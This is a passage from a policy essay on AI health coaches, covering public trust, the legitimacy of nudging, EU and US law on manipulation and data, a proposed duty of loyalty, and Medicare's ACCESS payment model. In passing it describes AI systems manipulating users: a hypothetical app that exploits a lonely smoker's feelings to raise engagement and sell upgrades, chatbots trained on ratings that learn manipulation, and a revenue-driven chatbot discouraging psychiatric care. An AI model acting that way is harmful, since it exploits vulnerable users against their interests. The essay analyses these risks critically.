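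Experience in government did not remove the bias. Among 107 senior state and local officials, the estimated gaps were 0.73 for the very liberal and 0.85 for the very conservative. A study of 48 mayors found an effect in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant at the 5% level. When Tannenbaum and colleagues removed the examples and sponsors in the first two experiments, liberals and conservatives judged the nudges similarly.

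Political sponsors can also affect whether people act on advice. *Endorsements vs. information* found that in October 2020, a COVID-19 vaccine endorsement by Donald Trump increased support among Republicans and reduced it among Democrats. Facts about how well vaccines worked raised people's intentions to get vaccinated by similar amounts across parties. If a politician promotes an AI health coach, supporters of the opposing party could therefore become less willing to use it.

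### Whom people trust with their health

In recent American polls, trust in most of the possible operators of an AI health coach is low. Health Populi's *Trust Is the #1 Public Health Issue* (2026) describes a survey by the communications firm Edelman in which "my employer" was the only institution that Americans trusted to do what is right about their health needs. Business in general, government, nongovernmental organizations and the media all fell in the untrusted range.

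In a February poll reported by CHCF (2026), a California health foundation, Californians trusted nurses and doctors but not insurers or drug companies. Only 54% trusted the health care system, and even fewer trusted large corporations or the federal government. According to KFF's *Health Information and Trust Polling Dashboard*, most Americans lack confidence in federal health agencies to carry out many of their main tasks.

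Attitudes toward AI tools are harder to interpret. In a poll of 1,343 adults by KFF, a health research organization, 77% worried about the privacy of medical information that people give to AI tools. But among the roughly one-third who had used AI for health advice, 41% had uploaded such information themselves (SSRS, *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust*, 2026). In a 2025 survey of people with private insurance, nearly half trusted AI health tools at least as much as their health care provider (EBRI, *Nearly Half of Consumers Trust AI as Much as or More Than*, 2026).

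These polls asked different people different questions, so their results can't be used to rank operators. Someone who trusts her employer on health may be thinking of good insurance and sick leave, and might still object if it read the messages she sent to a sleep coach. People may also trust an AI tool without thinking about the company that sets its objective. Government software seems to be different. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a Thai study which found that trust in the government's AI depended largely on trust in the government.

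### Trust and incentives point in different directions

Employers are the clearest example of an institution that people trust more than the evidence justifies. Their wellness programs have done poorly in large trials, and they may care more about attendance than health. People distrust insurers, even though an insurer has a strong financial reason to keep a sick member out of the hospital this year. People also have little trust in the federal government, although governments come closest to paying for a person's health for life.

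People have some reason to distrust insurers. An insurer decides which claims to pay, and a member whose claim was refused can reasonably remember that when the insurer's AI coach asks about their drinking. Trust partly reflects how an operator has treated people, so it can be low even when the operator would gain from helping them.

Trust increases the effect of bad advice as well as good, so it doesn't make an operator safe. Suppose two coaches each make 100,000 suggestions, of which 1,000 are harmful. If users follow 60% of the trusted coach's suggestions and 20% of the other's, the trusted coach leads to 600 harmful actions and the other to 200. The trusted coach also does three times as much good, so trust is valuable when the advice is sound, but people who trust a coach are less likely to check whether its advice is sound.

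People are also likely to tell more to an institution they trust. People in distress confided in Crisis Text Line because they trusted it, and those conversations made its data valuable to a customer service company.

### Five grounds for a right to steer

An operator can claim a right to influence people on the grounds that they consented, a democratic body authorized the operator, the operator has expertise, its program works, or anyone can leave the program.

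Consent requires that people know what they are agreeing to and can refuse. Someone who joins a clinical trial of a walking app after reading what it does has consented, unlike the people in Facebook's emotion experiment. An employee who would be penalized for refusing has at best consented under pressure. As software learns, the original consent covers less of what it does, because a user who agreed to reminders in January did not agree to a tactic the software learned in June.

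Democratic authorization can justify a program that some people dislike. If an elected council debates a vaccination reminder and votes to fund it, opponents can argue against it and later vote the council out. Facebook had no such authorization when it reminded Americans to vote. But legislators' approval covers only what they understood, and a majority can approve a program that treats a minority badly.

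Consulting the people a program will affect should strengthen its claim to legitimacy, but may not make it more popular. *Impact on nudge acceptability judgements of framing and consultation* found that telling participants about such a consultation could make a nudge less acceptable to them. This was unexpected, and the results varied between scenarios.

The original version of Tessa, the eating disorders chatbot, was supported by expertise, but no expert had checked the later version's new answers. Experts can also claim too much. Lepenies, MacKay and Quigley (2018) argue in *Three Challenges* that organizations like Britain's nudge unit rely on the authority of "behavioural sciences" without defining the term.

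Defenders of government nudges reply that something always influences people's choices, so a government might as well arrange those choices for people's benefit. *Libertarian-Paternalistic Policies* presents this argument alongside the objection that officials are human too and may be at least as likely to make mistakes as the people they nudge. Even an expert who is never wrong about nicotine does not know how much Rosa, the smoker with the quitting app, values a quiet evening.

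Good results give the diabetes prevention app a better claim to legitimacy than the Illinois wellness program, but results alone are not enough. If a neighbor secretly replaced Rosa's cigarettes with weaker ones and she quit, she could be glad she quit and still be right to be angry at the neighbor.

An operator can do less damage when people are free to leave. People can quit a startup's walking app, but they may not be able to quit a benefits office's program. The freedom to leave protects only people who know that someone is trying to change their behavior.

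The more an operator can do to people who refuse, the more of these five grounds it should have. A walking app that people choose for themselves may need only honest consent and an easy exit. A benefits office should also have legal authority for its program and good evidence that the program helps, and its clients should be able to refuse without losing money.

### Could the operator defend its method in public?

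An operator passes the publicity test if it would be willing to explain its method openly to the people it influences. Thaler and Sunstein took the idea from the philosopher John Rawls. In the version Bang and colleagues describe, a government may not adopt a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend to its citizens.

The home energy letters pass easily because the comparison with the neighbors is printed on the page. An app that waited until Rosa was lonely to tell her that her family was losing patience would fail. TikTok's time limit would also fail if Kentucky's allegations about it are true.

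Passing the test does not make a method fair. An employer, for example, may be willing to defend a large penalty for skipping a health screening. The test can also conflict with seeking approval. Tannenbaum and colleagues recommend minimizing partisan information about a nudge where feasible, which may lead to calmer judgments. But voters have good reason to ask who is behind a program, and an operator that hid its sponsor to win approval would be avoiding public scrutiny.

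Personalization makes the test harder to apply. Everyone can read the same cigarette warning and argue about it. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) argues that if an AI system influences each of a million people differently, they may share only a generic notice that the system "may contain nudges in the public interest." The paper compares such notices to cookie banners, which give people little real control.

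An operator could instead publish the rules behind the messages, including the system's objective, the data it uses and the tactics it is not allowed to use. Users could also ask why they got a particular message. People could then debate a rule such as "we send more messages to users who seem lonely" without reading anyone's private conversations.

### What happens when people know

The philosopher Luc Bovens suggested in 2009 that nudges "work best in the dark." If so, an operator would have to choose between being open and being effective. Researchers have tested his claim by comparing participants who are told about a nudge with others who face the same nudge without an explanation.

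In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, which states what medical treatment someone would want if they became too ill to speak for themselves. The form had a default answer. The researchers told some people about the default before they filled in the form and others afterward, then let them revise their choices. The default still influenced both groups.

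*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 results from 23 publications with 15,855 participants. Open nudges changed behavior slightly more than hidden ones, by 0.12 standard deviations, but that advantage is doubtful. Two corrections for publication bias reduced it to about zero, though a third raised it to 0.40. It also disappeared in an analysis of only the studies that included a group with no nudge.

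The results do not support Bovens's prediction, but they cover a narrow range of methods. Defaults account for 103 of the 117 results, and only two results come from field experiments. A default may still work after disclosure because people take it as a recommendation. A message that exploits loneliness has no such innocent explanation, so these studies cannot show that it would still work once the user knew about the tactic.

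The finding is less reassuring for users than for operators, because a warning that barely changes how people respond to a default does little to protect them from it. Bang and colleagues saw something similar when they asked people to choose between treatments for a disease outbreak, described once by lives saved and once by lives lost. Of the 88 people who gave inconsistent answers, only 46 wanted to change one after learning that the two descriptions were equivalent. An operator that discloses its methods is more honest than one that hides them, but it may influence people just as much.

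## What legal duties should bind an operator?

An operator should owe the people it coaches a legal duty of loyalty, which means putting their interests ahead of its own. The law should also prohibit using what people tell a coach in decisions about their insurance prices, jobs, credit or benefits. Most existing laws are narrower. They ban extreme manipulation, regulate how apps look and sell, or make operators disclose that a chatbot is not human.

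Suppose Rosa's quit-smoking app has learned from her messages that she is lonely, especially on evenings when her daughter hasn't called. The operator could use this to help her by having the app suggest that she call her sister. It could also have the app write "I missed you today" so that she opens it every night, or offer her a $15-a-month companion upgrade when she is most likely to say yes.

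### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits a short list of AI practices, including harmful manipulation. To establish a violation, an authority has to show three things about the system and a plausible causal link between them:

1. **Technique.** The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive methods.
2. **Distortion.** The methods aim to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, or have that effect, and lead them to do something they would not otherwise have done.
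3. **Significant harm.** The result causes serious physical, psychological or financial harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these elements. A manipulative technique can exploit a person's situation as well as a general bias, so a message timed for Rosa's loneliest evenings could count as manipulative. The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, such as when a system learns it through reinforcement learning, as the simulated chatbots trained on user ratings did. An operator has a defense if the behavior was incidental and the operator had taken suitable precautions.

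Harm is the hardest element to prove in Rosa's case. An unwanted $15 subscription is almost certainly too small. The nightly messages might qualify, but under the guidelines that depends on a companion app's effects. An app may break the ban if it makes users emotionally dependent, with addiction-like behavior and a risk of suicide. It does not break the ban if it uses a humanlike manner to keep people engaged but is not likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. Rosa could move from the permitted case to the prohibited one over a winter without any change to the software. Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025), in *Interactive AI and Human Behavior*, point out that most risk assessments are done once or at fixed intervals, so they can easily miss a gradual change like this.

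Article 5 separately bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. The Commission excludes loneliness because anyone can experience it, though exploiting loneliness may still violate the manipulation ban.

Neither ban covers lawful persuasion, in which the system is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people able to judge for themselves. The suggestion that Rosa call her sister would clearly be allowed. But the guidelines also permit a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to quit smoking, because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. An operator could therefore use a method on Rosa that it would be unwilling to explain to her, and still comply with the manipulation ban because the result was good for her by an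 objective standard rather than her own.

The AI Act reaches more kinds of operator than any other law discussed here. It excludes national security and pure research but has no general exemption for good causes, so it binds insurers, employers, nonprofits and public authorities as well as technology companies. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. But each member state decides whether its public authorities can be fined, so a health ministry might face no financial penalty.

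Enforcement started slowly. The bans took effect in February 2025, and Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* gives August 2, 2025 as the start date for penalties. Member states had to name their enforcement authorities by the same day, but many were late. The guidelines recommend reading the bans narrowly because the fines are high, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the line between persuasion and manipulation.

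### European rules on design and selling

Consumer law doesn't require significant harm, so it is more useful against ordinary commercial tricks. The EU's Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, from using interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, but that ban doesn't cover a private conversation between Rosa and her app.

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would close this gap. The law would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices and add rules for digital products. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the ban on manipulative interfaces would extend to every business that deals with consumers online, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide revenue for the most widespread violations. The European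 Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the law entered into force.

Consumer law protects people's commercial decisions, and Rosa buys nothing when she opens the app. The draft would still help her with the nightly messages in one respect, because it counts continuing to use a service as a commercial decision (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*).

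The remedy is weaker than the definition. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects that for addictive features, including some AI interactions, the draft mostly requires an off switch. The Commission considered having companies turn these features off by default, but rejected the idea partly because it would disrupt business models. Rosa would have to find the switch herself, which she might do if she were calm and already knew how the messages were affecting her.

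Whether the draft would stop the upgrade offer depends on how lonely Rosa is. The law gives extra protection to vulnerable consumers, and the new definition includes people in circumstances "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment." Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from a person's circumstances and not only from age or disability. But an authority might decide that a lonely Friday evening is not grave enough. The Commission's impact assessment had favored a general ban on personalized advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that the article on advertising omits this ban. The article does bar targeting based on sensitive data such as health records. Loneliness may not count as health data, although Rosa's smoking history probably does.

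The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would give children much stronger protection. Companies would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" when minors can use the chatbot. By default, they also could not reuse what a minor had said in earlier conversations, except for safety. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) observe in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

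Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, doubts that companies can tell in advance when attachment will become dependency. Roeingh also notes that memory can protect people, since a chatbot needs it to follow up on a suicidal remark from the day before. For an adult such as Rosa, a limit on memory would also stop the app from learning that her sister's jokes help. It would be better to regulate what the operator may use its memory of her for.

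Consumer law covers traders, so it does not cover a ministry that runs a free AI coach as a public service, and probably does not cover an employer that gives one to its staff. Whether an organization counts as a trader depends on what it does, not on its legal form. In 2013, the Court of Justice held that the directive on unfair practices applied to a German public health insurance fund that had misled members about the cost of leaving. A nonprofit could also count as a trader if it sells subscriptions, but might not if it gives everything away.

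### American consumer law

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Many small losses can add up to a substantial injury, so the upgrade offer is easier to challenge under this ban than under the AI Act. If 200,000 lonely users each paid $180 a year for something they wouldn't otherwise have bought, they would lose $36 million a year in total, and they could hardly avoid a tactic they didn't know about.

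The nearest precedent is the FTC's case against BetterHelp, an online counseling company. The FTC alleged that BetterHelp had promised to keep people's health information private and then shared some of it with Facebook and other companies for advertising. In 2023 BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million in refunds and to stop sharing health data for advertising. The FTC would have a harder case against an operator that promised Rosa nothing, because it would have to prove unfairness. In September 2025 the agency opened an inquiry into AI companions, without accusing any company of wrongdoing. It ordered seven companies to explain how they test their companions for harm and how they make money from engagement.

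The FTC can usually seek fines only after a company has broken an earlier order or a specific rule, so the first use of a new deceptive tactic may cost a company little. The FTC also has no authority over government agencies or most genuine nonprofits, and it leaves most of the insurance business to the states. State attorneys general can sue some of these operators under their own consumer laws, as Kentucky did with TikTok.

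### State laws on AI companions and AI therapy

In 2025 several states passed laws for chatbots that act as friends or therapists. Four of them show the main approaches.

| State and start date | What it covers | What operators must do | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, November 2025 | Companions that remember users, ask unprompted about feelings and keep up personal conversations | Look for signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to help; tell users regularly that they are not talking to a human | Up to $15,000 a day |
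| California, January 2026 | Chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Follow and publish a suicide-prevention protocol; disclose the AI if people could mistake it for a human; remind known minors to take breaks | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
| Utah, May 2025 | Chatbots that people would reasonably believe can provide therapy or treat mental health conditions | Disclose the AI; not sell users' conversations or use them to target advertising | Up to $2,500 per violation |
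| Illinois, August 2025 | Therapy by AI | Leave therapy to licensed professionals, who may use AI for supporting tasks | Up to $10,000 per violation |

The New York and California laws could save lives, but they would hardly change what happens to Rosa. She already knows her app is a machine, and after telling her so, it could still say that it missed her. An early version of the California bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage heavy use, but legislators removed that part before passing the bill.

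Utah's law comes closest to addressing the problem. If Rosa's app counts as a mental health chatbot, its operator may not use what she types to choose which vitamins to advertise to her. But the law does let the operator use it to decide when to advertise the chatbot itself, so the upgrade offer might be legal.

Illinois's ban on AI therapy exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, so an operator has a reason to call the same conversation "coaching." The ban could also leave some people who can't afford a therapist without any help, because the chatbot they might have used is now illegal.

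These laws can apply to nonprofits, and the Illinois law would have been relevant to a chatbot like Tessa. It is less certain that they apply to employers and governments. New York exempts systems that a business uses solely for internal purposes, and an employer might cite that exemption to defend a wellness coach. All four laws also seem to be written for private services.

### A duty of loyalty

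A fiduciary has a legal duty to act for another person's benefit. Lawyers and doctors are fiduciaries because they learn people's secrets and do work their clients cannot easily check. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the legal scholar Jack Balkin argued that companies holding large amounts of personal data are in a similar position. These "information fiduciaries" would owe users care, confidentiality and loyalty, though less than a doctor owes, because people don't expect a social network to look after their health. They do expect that of an AI health coach, so by this reasoning its operator would owe users more than a social network would.

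The duty would address Rosa's case more directly than any rule about technique. The upgrade offer would violate it because the operator would be using something she told it in confidence to profit at her expense, and she wouldn't have to prove serious harm. A court could also ask why the operator chose the nightly messages. An internal test in which "I missed you" won because it raised daily use would be strong evidence of disloyalty. The suggestion to call her sister relies on the same private fact but would comply with the duty.

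Balkin also had a constitutional reason for favoring a loyalty law. American courts protect commercial speech, and a company might argue that this protection covers its chatbot's messages. Courts have long allowed laws that stop lawyers and doctors from using clients' information against them, which could help a loyalty law survive such a challenge. This argument has become riskier since 2018, when the Supreme Court refused to treat professional speech as a separate category with less protection.

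The best-known critics are Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), they argued that the directors of a typical American company already owe loyalty to the corporation and its shareholders. If a social network earns more when people stay online too long, its directors cannot serve both shareholders and users. They also thought the proposal would leave the business model in place. Companies that depend on targeted advertising could call themselves fiduciaries, stop a few flagrant abuses and otherwise carry on, while legislators lost interest in stronger measures such as breaking them up or restricting those ads.

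Balkin answered in 2020 that directors pursue profit within the law. A factory's shareholders cannot demand that it dump waste illegally, and a statute could likewise require companies to put users' interests above revenue. This answers most of the shareholder objection. He added that a real duty would force companies to change how they make money, and that legislators can adopt it along with competition law. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed a version of this duty that would bar companies from designing products or using data in ways that conflict with the best interests of people who trust them.

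The objection about business models is harder to answer, because a company can profit from disloyalty even when it is illegal. Suppose an operator with €200 million in annual revenue earns an extra €4 million a year by exploiting lonely users, and a loyalty law has the same maximum fine as the AI Act, which for this company is €35 million. If the operator has a 10% chance of being caught each year, the expected annual fine is at most €3.5 million, so the tactic is still profitable. A duty of loyalty needs frequent inspections or much larger penalties, and works best where the operator's income doesn't depend on breaking it.

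Congress has not adopted a general duty of loyalty for online services. Senator Brian Schatz and others introduced the Data Care Act in 2018, which would impose duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality on these services. They have reintroduced it several times, but it has not passed. Another law does require the people who run a private employer's health plan to act solely in the interest of its members. Courts generally apply this duty to running the plan, not designing it, so an employer may be free to include an AI coach for its own reasons but not to run the coach against the members' interests.

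A new statute could and should extend the duty to nonprofits. When Crisis Text Line's board decided to share texters' conversations, none of its members had a legal duty to put the texters first. Governments are a more difficult case. A health department cannot promise each resident undivided loyalty because it acts for everyone, and it may send Rosa's neighbor a vaccination reminder mainly to protect other people. It can still promise to use what residents tell its coach only to help them, though that is closer to a rule about data than a duty of loyalty.

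### Keeping coaching data out of other decisions

Information about Rosa's loneliness could also hurt her if it reached someone who has never sent her a message. A life insurer might charge her more after a relapse, or an employer might pass her over because she sounds fragile.

The AI Act's ban on social scoring prevents some of this. It applies when an AI system evaluates people over time by their behavior or personal traits and the result leads to unfavorable treatment that is in an unrelated setting, unjustified, or disproportionate. A benefits office that reduced Rosa's payments because software scored her conversations with a health coach would probably violate the ban. It is less clear whether the ban covers an insurer that uses its own coach to set its prices, since the insurer would say the setting is the same.

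Article 5 also prohibits employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The definition of emotion recognition covers emotions inferred from the face, the voice or other biometric data. An employer's AI coach therefore may not infer sadness from a driver's voice, but it might be allowed to infer it from what he types.

Under Europe's general data protection law, an organization that collects personal data for one purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. The rule binds employers, charities and public agencies, but a legislature can authorize exceptions and people can consent to new uses.

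American protection is patchier. Washington State's My Health My Data Act restricts the collection, sharing and sale of health information that HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, doesn't cover. It applies to nonprofits as well as companies, but it leaves out government agencies and people acting as employees, even though government and the workplace are two of the settings where refusing a coach is hardest.

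The omission of governments matters because they can use personal data for purposes other than the one it was given for. In June 2025, federal officials gave the Department of Homeland Security personal data on millions of people enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, including information about immigration status. States sued, and in August a judge blocked the use of those states' data for immigration enforcement, but in December he allowed officials to share basic details such as addresses. People had given this information to get medical care, just as they might confide in a public health coach to get help.

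Consent is a poor safeguard even when nobody applies pressure. Suppose four people cost a life insurer $100, $200, $300 and $400 a year, and it charges each of them the average, $250. It then offers anyone who shares their coaching records a price equal to their own cost. The two who cost the least accept. The other two cost $350 on average, so the insurer raises their price, and the person who costs $300 now has a reason to share as well. The last person pays $400 whether or not she shares, because the insurer can infer her cost from her refusal. The legal scholar Scott Peppet described this process in *Unraveling Privacy* (2011). To prevent it, the law has to forbid the insurer to use the records, even when a customer volunteers them.

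A strong rule would therefore list the decisions in which coaching data may not be used: insurance pricing, hiring and firing, credit, and eligibility for benefits. It would bind whoever makes the decision as well as the coach's operator, including governments and nonprofits, and would cover conclusions drawn from the data, such as a "resilience score." Rosa could still send her records to her doctor, or use them as evidence if she appealed a refusal of disability benefits.

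Drivers became safer when an insurer monitored them in exchange for a discount, and banning insurers from using coaching data to set premiums would give up similar gains in health. Insurers could recover some of those gains by rewarding a walk or a screening with a voucher, as many already do, as long as they didn't use the record of who earned one to set premiums.

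## How should these systems be paid for, designed and checked?

A behavior-change system is most likely to serve its users when one organization pays for it, another runs it and a third measures the results. Users should also be able to change its goal, and the software should not be required to message them. These arrangements help no matter who operates the system, because an operator can more easily keep a legal duty when it earns nothing by breaking it.

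### Medicare's experiment with separate roles

An operator that judges its own program can choose a measure that makes it look good. TikTok allegedly counted good press as a success for its time limit, and Vitality compared its most engaged members with less engaged ones. A payer that relies on such measures may keep renewing a program that has no effect.

Medicare is testing a way to divide the roles of payer, operator and evaluator. On July 5, 2026, it launched ACCESS, a ten-year experiment in paying for technology-based care of chronic disease. The agency that runs Medicare, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), pays for the care. Online clinics, app developers and makers of wearable devices operate the programs, but they must first enroll as Medicare providers and appoint a physician to oversee care. A federally funded independent evaluation will compare costs and health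 outcomes.

Under CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications*, a patient signs up with an operator directly or through a doctor's referral. The operator must confirm the diagnosis, explain that joining is voluntary and record the patient's consent. After 90 days, the patient can leave or switch operators at any time.

CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* gives the most an operator can receive for each patient.

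| Conditions | What has to improve or stay under control | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure, or two of: prediabetes, unhealthy cholesterol, excess weight | Blood pressure, weight, blood sugar, cholesterol | $360 | $180 |
| Diabetes, kidney disease or clogged arteries | The same four | $420 | $210 |
| Chronic muscle or joint pain | Pain and physical function | $180 | None |
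| Depression or anxiety | Symptoms | $180 | $90 |

At $15 to $35 a month, an operator cannot afford many hours of a nurse's time, so the rates favor software.

CMS pays up to half of its share during the year and settles the rest after 12 months. The operator earns the full amount if at least half of its patients meet all their targets. A patient whose upper blood pressure reading starts at 160 must lower it by 15 points or to below 130. If she meets that target but misses her weight target, she does not count toward that half.

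### How an operator can get paid for easy patients

Below the 50% threshold, CMS reduces the payment in proportion, but never by more than half:

share of full payment = success rate ÷ 50%, with a minimum of 50% and a maximum of 100%

An additional success therefore raises the payment only while the success rate is between 25% and 50%. An operator at 60% earns nothing more from Medicare by helping the patients who are still struggling. CMS says the 50% threshold will rise with each year of participation, but the published rates leave it unchanged for everyone through 2027.

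The formula also rewards operators for choosing patients who would succeed anyway. Suppose two apps, Alder and Birch, each enroll 1,000 people with high blood pressure. Alder recruits at running clubs and looks for people whose blood pressure is slightly above the target. Birch recruits at a clinic in a poor neighborhood. Medicare's share of the $360 is $288 per patient.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
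| Would meet their targets without the app | 600 | 150 |
| Meet their targets with the app | 600 | 400 |
| People the app helped | 0 | 250 |
| Medicare's payment | $288,000 | $230,400 |

CMS has taken some precautions. It bases targets partly on each patient's starting point, so operators have less reason to avoid people who are far from healthy levels. It usually pays only the lower rate for patients who already meet every target when they join. Patients who quit or stop responding still count in the success rate, so an operator cannot improve its results by losing patients who are doing badly. Operators may propose their own medical grounds for excluding patients, but CMS has to approve them, and no operator may exclude a whole condition.

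These rules do not remove Alder's advantage. A patient who starts at 132 needs to lose only three points, which can happen by chance from one reading to the next.

Risk adjustment could narrow the gap. CMS would predict how many of each operator's patients should succeed, given their age, illnesses and starting measurements, and pay for results above the prediction. If the prediction were perfect, Alder would earn no bonus and Birch would earn one for 250 people. ACCESS uses risk adjustment for the results in its public directory of operators, but its payments are flat, as McDermott+'s *Assessing ACCESS* points out.

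Real predictions are far from perfect. According to PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for a single public insurer, the formula CMS has used in some other payment programs explains only 12% of the variation in patients' spending. A formula for blood pressure might predict better, but an operator could still select motivated patients, as an insurer can attract runners.

A holdout group deals with this problem because the people in it also wanted to join. In the first year of ACCESS, CMS randomly assigns one in ten applicants to a comparison group. They keep their usual Medicare care and must wait 12 months before joining. If 1,000 people applied to Alder, about 60% of both the 900 admitted and the 100 held out would meet the targets, showing that the app did nothing. For Birch, 40% of those admitted and 15% of those held out would meet them.

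The comparison is less reliable for small operators. Chance could shift Alder's result by about 10 percentage points either way with 1,000 applicants, and by about 23 with 200.

ACCESS does not use its holdout group to set payments, so Alder would still get its $288,000. The evaluation relies heavily on Medicare claims and surveys. Claims rarely include blood pressure readings, so the evaluators will need another source to make the comparison described here. CMS may shrink or drop the holdout group after the first year, which would make it hard to learn whether any benefit lasts. A better rule would pay large operators a bonus for each success beyond the holdout group's rate, and pool the results of small operators.

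A holdout group also cannot show what would happen to people who never apply. AJMC (2026) reports research finding that patients in Medicare's largest voluntary payment programs are more often White and less often poor or rural than other Medicare patients. ACCESS adds $15 in the first year for rural patients in its two heart and metabolic groups to cover the cost of shipping devices, but that may not be enough to change where operators look for customers.

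### Other ways to earn the payment

An operator can also choose to measure when the patient is doing well. For depression, anxiety and pain, it may submit the final score up to 180 days before the year ends, and CMS does not cancel the success if the patient later gets worse. Suppose a patient with depression has a 30% chance of a good enough score in any month. An operator that measured every month for six months and submitted the first good enough score would succeed 88% of the time if the months were independent. Moods persist, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 30%. CMS collects later scores for audits and should let them affect the payment too.

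Another rule could lead operators to discourage patients from getting help elsewhere. To avoid paying twice, CMS cuts an operator's payment if more than 10% of its patients start certain treatments for the same condition with someone else. For depression and anxiety, the list includes a psychiatric evaluation. A chatbot trained to maximize revenue could learn to talk patients out of seeing a psychiatrist, even if nobody at the company wanted that. The rules require operators to refer patients whose needs go beyond the program, and patients can still see any Medicare provider, but an auditor should also check what the chatbot tells people who mention a psychiatrist.

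ACCESS is growing before anyone knows whether it works. The first 12-month periods don't end until July 2027. Payerchin (2026) reports in *New Medicare ACCESS model aims to reward results, not volume* that CMS accepted 160 organizations for the launch. Private payers that cover 165 million Americans have promised to adopt similar payment methods. Vaidya (2026) reports in *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* that four more groups of patients will become eligible in spring 2027. One group is people who want to quit tobacco, so an app like Rosa's could take part.

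Some of the money still pays for activity, although Health Secretary Kennedy said at the September event that Payerchin covered, "When we pay for activity instead of outcomes, we get more activity." Clinicians can bill about $30, up to three times a year, for reviewing a patient's progress and writing a short note, plus about $10 for helping the patient get started. NCPA's *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS* (2026), from a trade group for independent pharmacies, advertises that "just three patient engagements a year" could earn a pharmacy $100, more than half of what an operator can earn in a year for treating someone's depression.

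### An objective that allows silence

Payment rules influence which results an operator wants, but the software still has to decide whether to send a message at 7 p.m. A simple objective for that decision has a benefit, a burden and a constraint:

choose *a* to maximize *B*(*a*) − *w* · *C*(*a*), using only actions the user has allowed

*B* is the expected progress toward the user's own goal. *C* is the burden, including interruption, annoyance and lost privacy. The user sets the weight *w* and can change it or the goal at any time. Staying silent scores zero, so the system acts only when it expects the benefit to exceed the weighted burden.

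*Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that shows why silence and questions belong on the list. An older person who misses a dose of medicine may have forgotten it, may be confused, may be ill from the pills, or may have decided to stop taking them. A standard reminder is suitable only if the person forgot.

This man, whom we'll call Walter, wants to avoid another stroke without feeling dizzy, and he has set *w* at 1. The system uses his history to estimate how likely each explanation is. The points in the table are invented, and a negative number means the action does harm.

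| Action | Forgot (60%) | Side effects (20%) | Refused (15%) | Confused (5%) | Expected benefit | Burden | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Send a reminder | +10 | −5 | 0 | −20 | 4.0 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Ask if something is wrong | +9 | +10 | 0 | +20 | 8.4 | 2 | 6.4 |
| Call his daughter | +9 | +10 | 0 | +80 | 11.4 | 4 | 7.4 |

The call has the highest score, but Walter has allowed calls to his daughter only after two missed days. The system therefore asks him whether something is wrong. If he answers that he and his doctor have stopped the pills, "refused" becomes certain, every message has a negative score and the system sends nothing more. If Walter had been tired of messages and had raised *w* to 5, the system would have sent nothing from the start.

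An operator paid for engagement would count his reply as a success in itself. Ding and colleagues reject engagement and dependence as measures of success, and would limit an agent's actions by consent, safety, uncertainty and how easily the person could undo the result. This is a design proposal. The hard part in practice is estimating numbers like those in the table. If the system estimates a 2% chance of side effects when the real chance is 20%, it will favor reminders too much.

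The constraint should also cover tactics. Walter might allow facts, reminders and help with planning, but forbid guilt, false urgency and messages timed for when he is lonely. An operator who uses fixed templates can check every message in advance. But a language model can turn an approved reminder into one that makes him feel guilty with just a few words, so someone has to test its wording regularly.

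Another term can penalize the system for changing what people want. The operator could ask users and a holdout group the same questions every few months. Suppose 40% of each group want daily messages at the start, and six months later 70% of users and 45% of the holdout group do. The system has probably raised demand for its own messages by 25 percentage points, and its score should drop as a result. The penalty should not apply to changes users requested, such as learning to enjoy vegetables. It works only for groups, because nobody can observe what Walter would have wanted without the system.

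### Checking a program that reports savings

An insurer spends $10 million to offer a walking coach to 100,000 members. During the year, the 40,000 people who use it every week have average medical bills of $5,000, while the other 60,000 average $5,500. The operator multiplies the $500 difference by 40,000 and reports $20 million in savings, twice the cost.

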